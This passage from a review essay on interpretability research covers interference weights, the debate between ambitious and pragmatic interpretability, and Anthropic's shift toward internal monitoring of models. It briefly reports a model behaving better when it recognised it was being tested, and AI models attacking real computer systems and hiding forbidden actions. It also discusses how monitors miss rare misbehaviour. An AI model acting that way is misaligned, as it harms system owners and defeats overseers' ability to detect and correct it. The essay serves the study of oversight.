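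Turner and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of features would leave the problem of interference weights, which are useless or harmful connections that arise because features share dimensions. Anthropic's researchers had already found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

If researchers could identify the interference weights, they might be able to remove them and get a network that is much simpler to read. In an earlier toy model, a connection's effect on the loss showed whether it belonged to the circuit that training was meant to produce. Turner and colleagues have trained a one-layer language model and broken it down into direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They score each connection by how much it changes the output and by whether that change makes the model's predictions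 better or worse.

A network simplified in this way may be enough to understand what the model has learned, but not to rule out dangerous behaviour. A connection can look irrelevant because the two features it links never occur together in ordinary text. If an unusual prompt activates both, the original network will use the connection and the simplified one will not. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit connections that were removed to make the account easier to read.

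### Ambitious and practical aims

Because of these difficulties, researchers disagree about which goal is worth the effort. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse engineering. Barez and colleagues list six orientations in the field. Two of them are ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, and pragmatic interpretability, which aims at useful safety measures. The others include studying how models learn and getting models to interpret themselves.

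In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the long-term goal of interpretability to a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, because he was worried that very powerful systems would arrive before anyone understood them. Such a scan would work only if dangerous tendencies left recognisable traces, but it would not require a readable account of every component. Even with a high probability of finding problems, it could miss some.

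Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against the mechanistic programme a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare large models to complex systems such as the weather and the mind, which people do not understand by tracing every small interaction. They think that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp may leave out too much of a huge model, and that years of work have produced little of practical value. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty.

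Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao disputes the charge that there has been little progress, arguing that researchers have been finding simpler circuits that match their models more faithfully, which is measurable progress even before it has a practical use. Gao also rejects the view that partial or top-down methods would be enough, because an understanding of the mechanism is more likely to remain correct in situations nobody has tested.

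The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model supports Gao's second reply, because the researchers used its mechanism to predict failures on long lists before they had seen any. The circuit is weaker evidence against the complexity objection, because it covers a single choice in a specially trained model. Cammarata's results, if they hold up, would be more direct evidence against that objection because they concern ordinary models.

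The comparison with the weather also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott less than it seems to. Traditional weather forecasts simulate physical equations on a coarse grid. They leave out individual molecules but still describe the mechanism at a larger scale. The comparison is therefore a reason to look for mechanisms at the right scale in neural networks rather than ignore them. That scale might be larger than a neuron or a feature.

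*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that over the previous year a team at Google DeepMind had turned, for practical reasons, from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve problems directly. The team chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and that suit its skills, and it measures progress with experiments. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes grounding the work in "proxy tasks", which researchers can test on current models and which stand in for a safety problem they expect later.

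Their main example is work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in safety tests was hard to interpret. Researchers found directions in its activations related to this awareness. When they suppressed these directions and reran the tests, misbehaviour rose somewhat. The experiment gave the developers useful information about a model they were about to release, and they didn't need to reverse-engineer it first.

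Someone with Gao's view could reply that suppressing a direction may also change other things. If misbehaviour rises, it could be because the model no longer represents its situation as a test, or because the intervention has impaired its decision-making. Researchers can partly check this by suppressing unrelated directions of the same size. To be more certain, they would have to understand enough of the mechanism to know what else the model uses the direction for. The practical approach allows this, since researchers can study a mechanism in more detail when a problem requires it.

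Proxy tasks also keep researchers from being misled by tools that only seem informative. Someone who judged the tools in the study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues by how sensible their output looked would not have noticed that the tools failed to improve forecasts overall. But success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real problem. A detector that finds deliberately planted deception in today's models might not find deception that arises naturally in a more capable one. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of mechanistic interpretability.

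### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has long been among the main supporters of the ambitious programme. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that it expects to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

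Most of Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs now. Developers can monitor a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning, but this becomes less effective if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers increasingly need to investigate why.

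Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, while translating activations into text has been more tractable. This does not mean a complete account is impossible. It is no longer the team's main focus, but the team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, including descriptions at different levels of abstraction.

The team's current work needs several kinds of prediction. To monitor a model for misbehaviour that it does not mention in its reasoning, the team must predict particular properties while the model is running. To investigate an incident, researchers can replay the run and change the context to see what affected the model's decision. Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will shape future models. Even the complete internal state of the current model is not enough for that, because the next model will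 have different weights. This aim is close to Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study how a system learns.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This falls well short of the standard Amodei wanted to reach by 2027.

Misbehaviour is especially hard to detect reliably when it is rare. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks will miss ten cases and raise about 10,090 alarms, of which only 90 are real.

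A monitor like this can still be useful alongside others. If reading the model's written reasoning catches 80 of the 100 cases and the internal monitor catches half of the rest, 10 get through instead of 20. This works only if the two methods fail on different cases. Internal monitoring is most valuable when a model does not write down its reasons, but researchers then have the least evidence for checking whether the monitor is right.
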